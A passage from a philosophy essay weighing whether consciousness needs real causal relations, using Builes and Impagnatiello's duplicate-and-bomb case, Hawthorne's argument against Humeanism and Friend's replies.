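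Builes and Impagnatiello give an argument in *Experience and Time* that makes this hard to accept. They imagine a person staring at a red wall, and a perfect duplicate staring at an identical wall in another room. A bomb has an even chance of destroying the duplicate just after noon. If the duplicate is conscious at noon only when the bomb doesn't go off, then at noon there is an even chance that the duplicate is already conscious. Builes and Impagnatiello don't think it can be a matter of chance whether someone is conscious now. They use the case to argue against the view that even the most basic experiences take some minimum length of time, but the same reasoning applies to a brain whose present causal relations depend on later events.

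### Which claim to give up

Few philosophers have answered Friend directly. The State University of New York's record of *Why I'm not a Humean* lists two citations in the Scopus database. Under Hawthorne's argument, Humeans must still accept that consciousness depends on distant facts, give up Humeanism, or deny that consciousness needs causes.

A Humean who accepts the dependence, as Lewis did, can still judge the rock, the replay and the simulated brain much as other people do, because as far as anyone knows the same physical laws hold throughout the observable universe. Even a universe full of Boltzmann brains would not be Plenitude World, because the fluctuations that produced them would still follow physical laws. But if every arrangement of Egan's dust were real, the result would resemble Plenitude World. On Lewis's theory it would contain no causes of the kind found in our brains,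 so a Humean who thinks consciousness needs such causes would have to say it contained no minds like ours.

Builes and Impagnatiello reject Humeanism. Citing Hawthorne and Pallies, they argue that anyone who thinks physical duplicates must have the same experiences has to reject it. They think the most basic experiences occur at single instants, so if Humeanism were true, a duplicate of someone in pain could stay frozen in one state and be in pain forever. They avoid this strange consequence by giving physical states causal powers that necessitate what comes next. An exact duplicate would have the same powers, so it would have to go on to another state and could not stay frozen forever.

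If the same powers make a brain state necessitate its immediate successors, a series of brain states can't be a series of unrelated accidents. For each new state to occur by chance, something would first have to stop the previous one from having its normal effects.

A Humean will object that no experiment could distinguish a world with powers from one with the same regularities and no powers. Friend partly disagrees. He argues that if consciousness depends on causal relations and people can tell that they are conscious, then they can observe a difference made by at least the causal relations that constitute their own consciousness. He doesn't claim that anyone can see a tie between two events or identify these relations on a brain scan.

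Humeans can instead keep Hawthorne's first premise and reject the second. Whether someone had a headache would then depend only on what happened in and around their brain, not on the rest of the universe. Humeans would have to accept that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a brain in pain would be in pain too, even if nothing in it caused anything else. But they wouldn't have to accept that rocks, or even replays, are conscious. A clamped brain contains currents that a normal brain doesn't, and unconnected neurons lack the signals that normally pass between them, so neither is an exact physical duplicate of a working brain.
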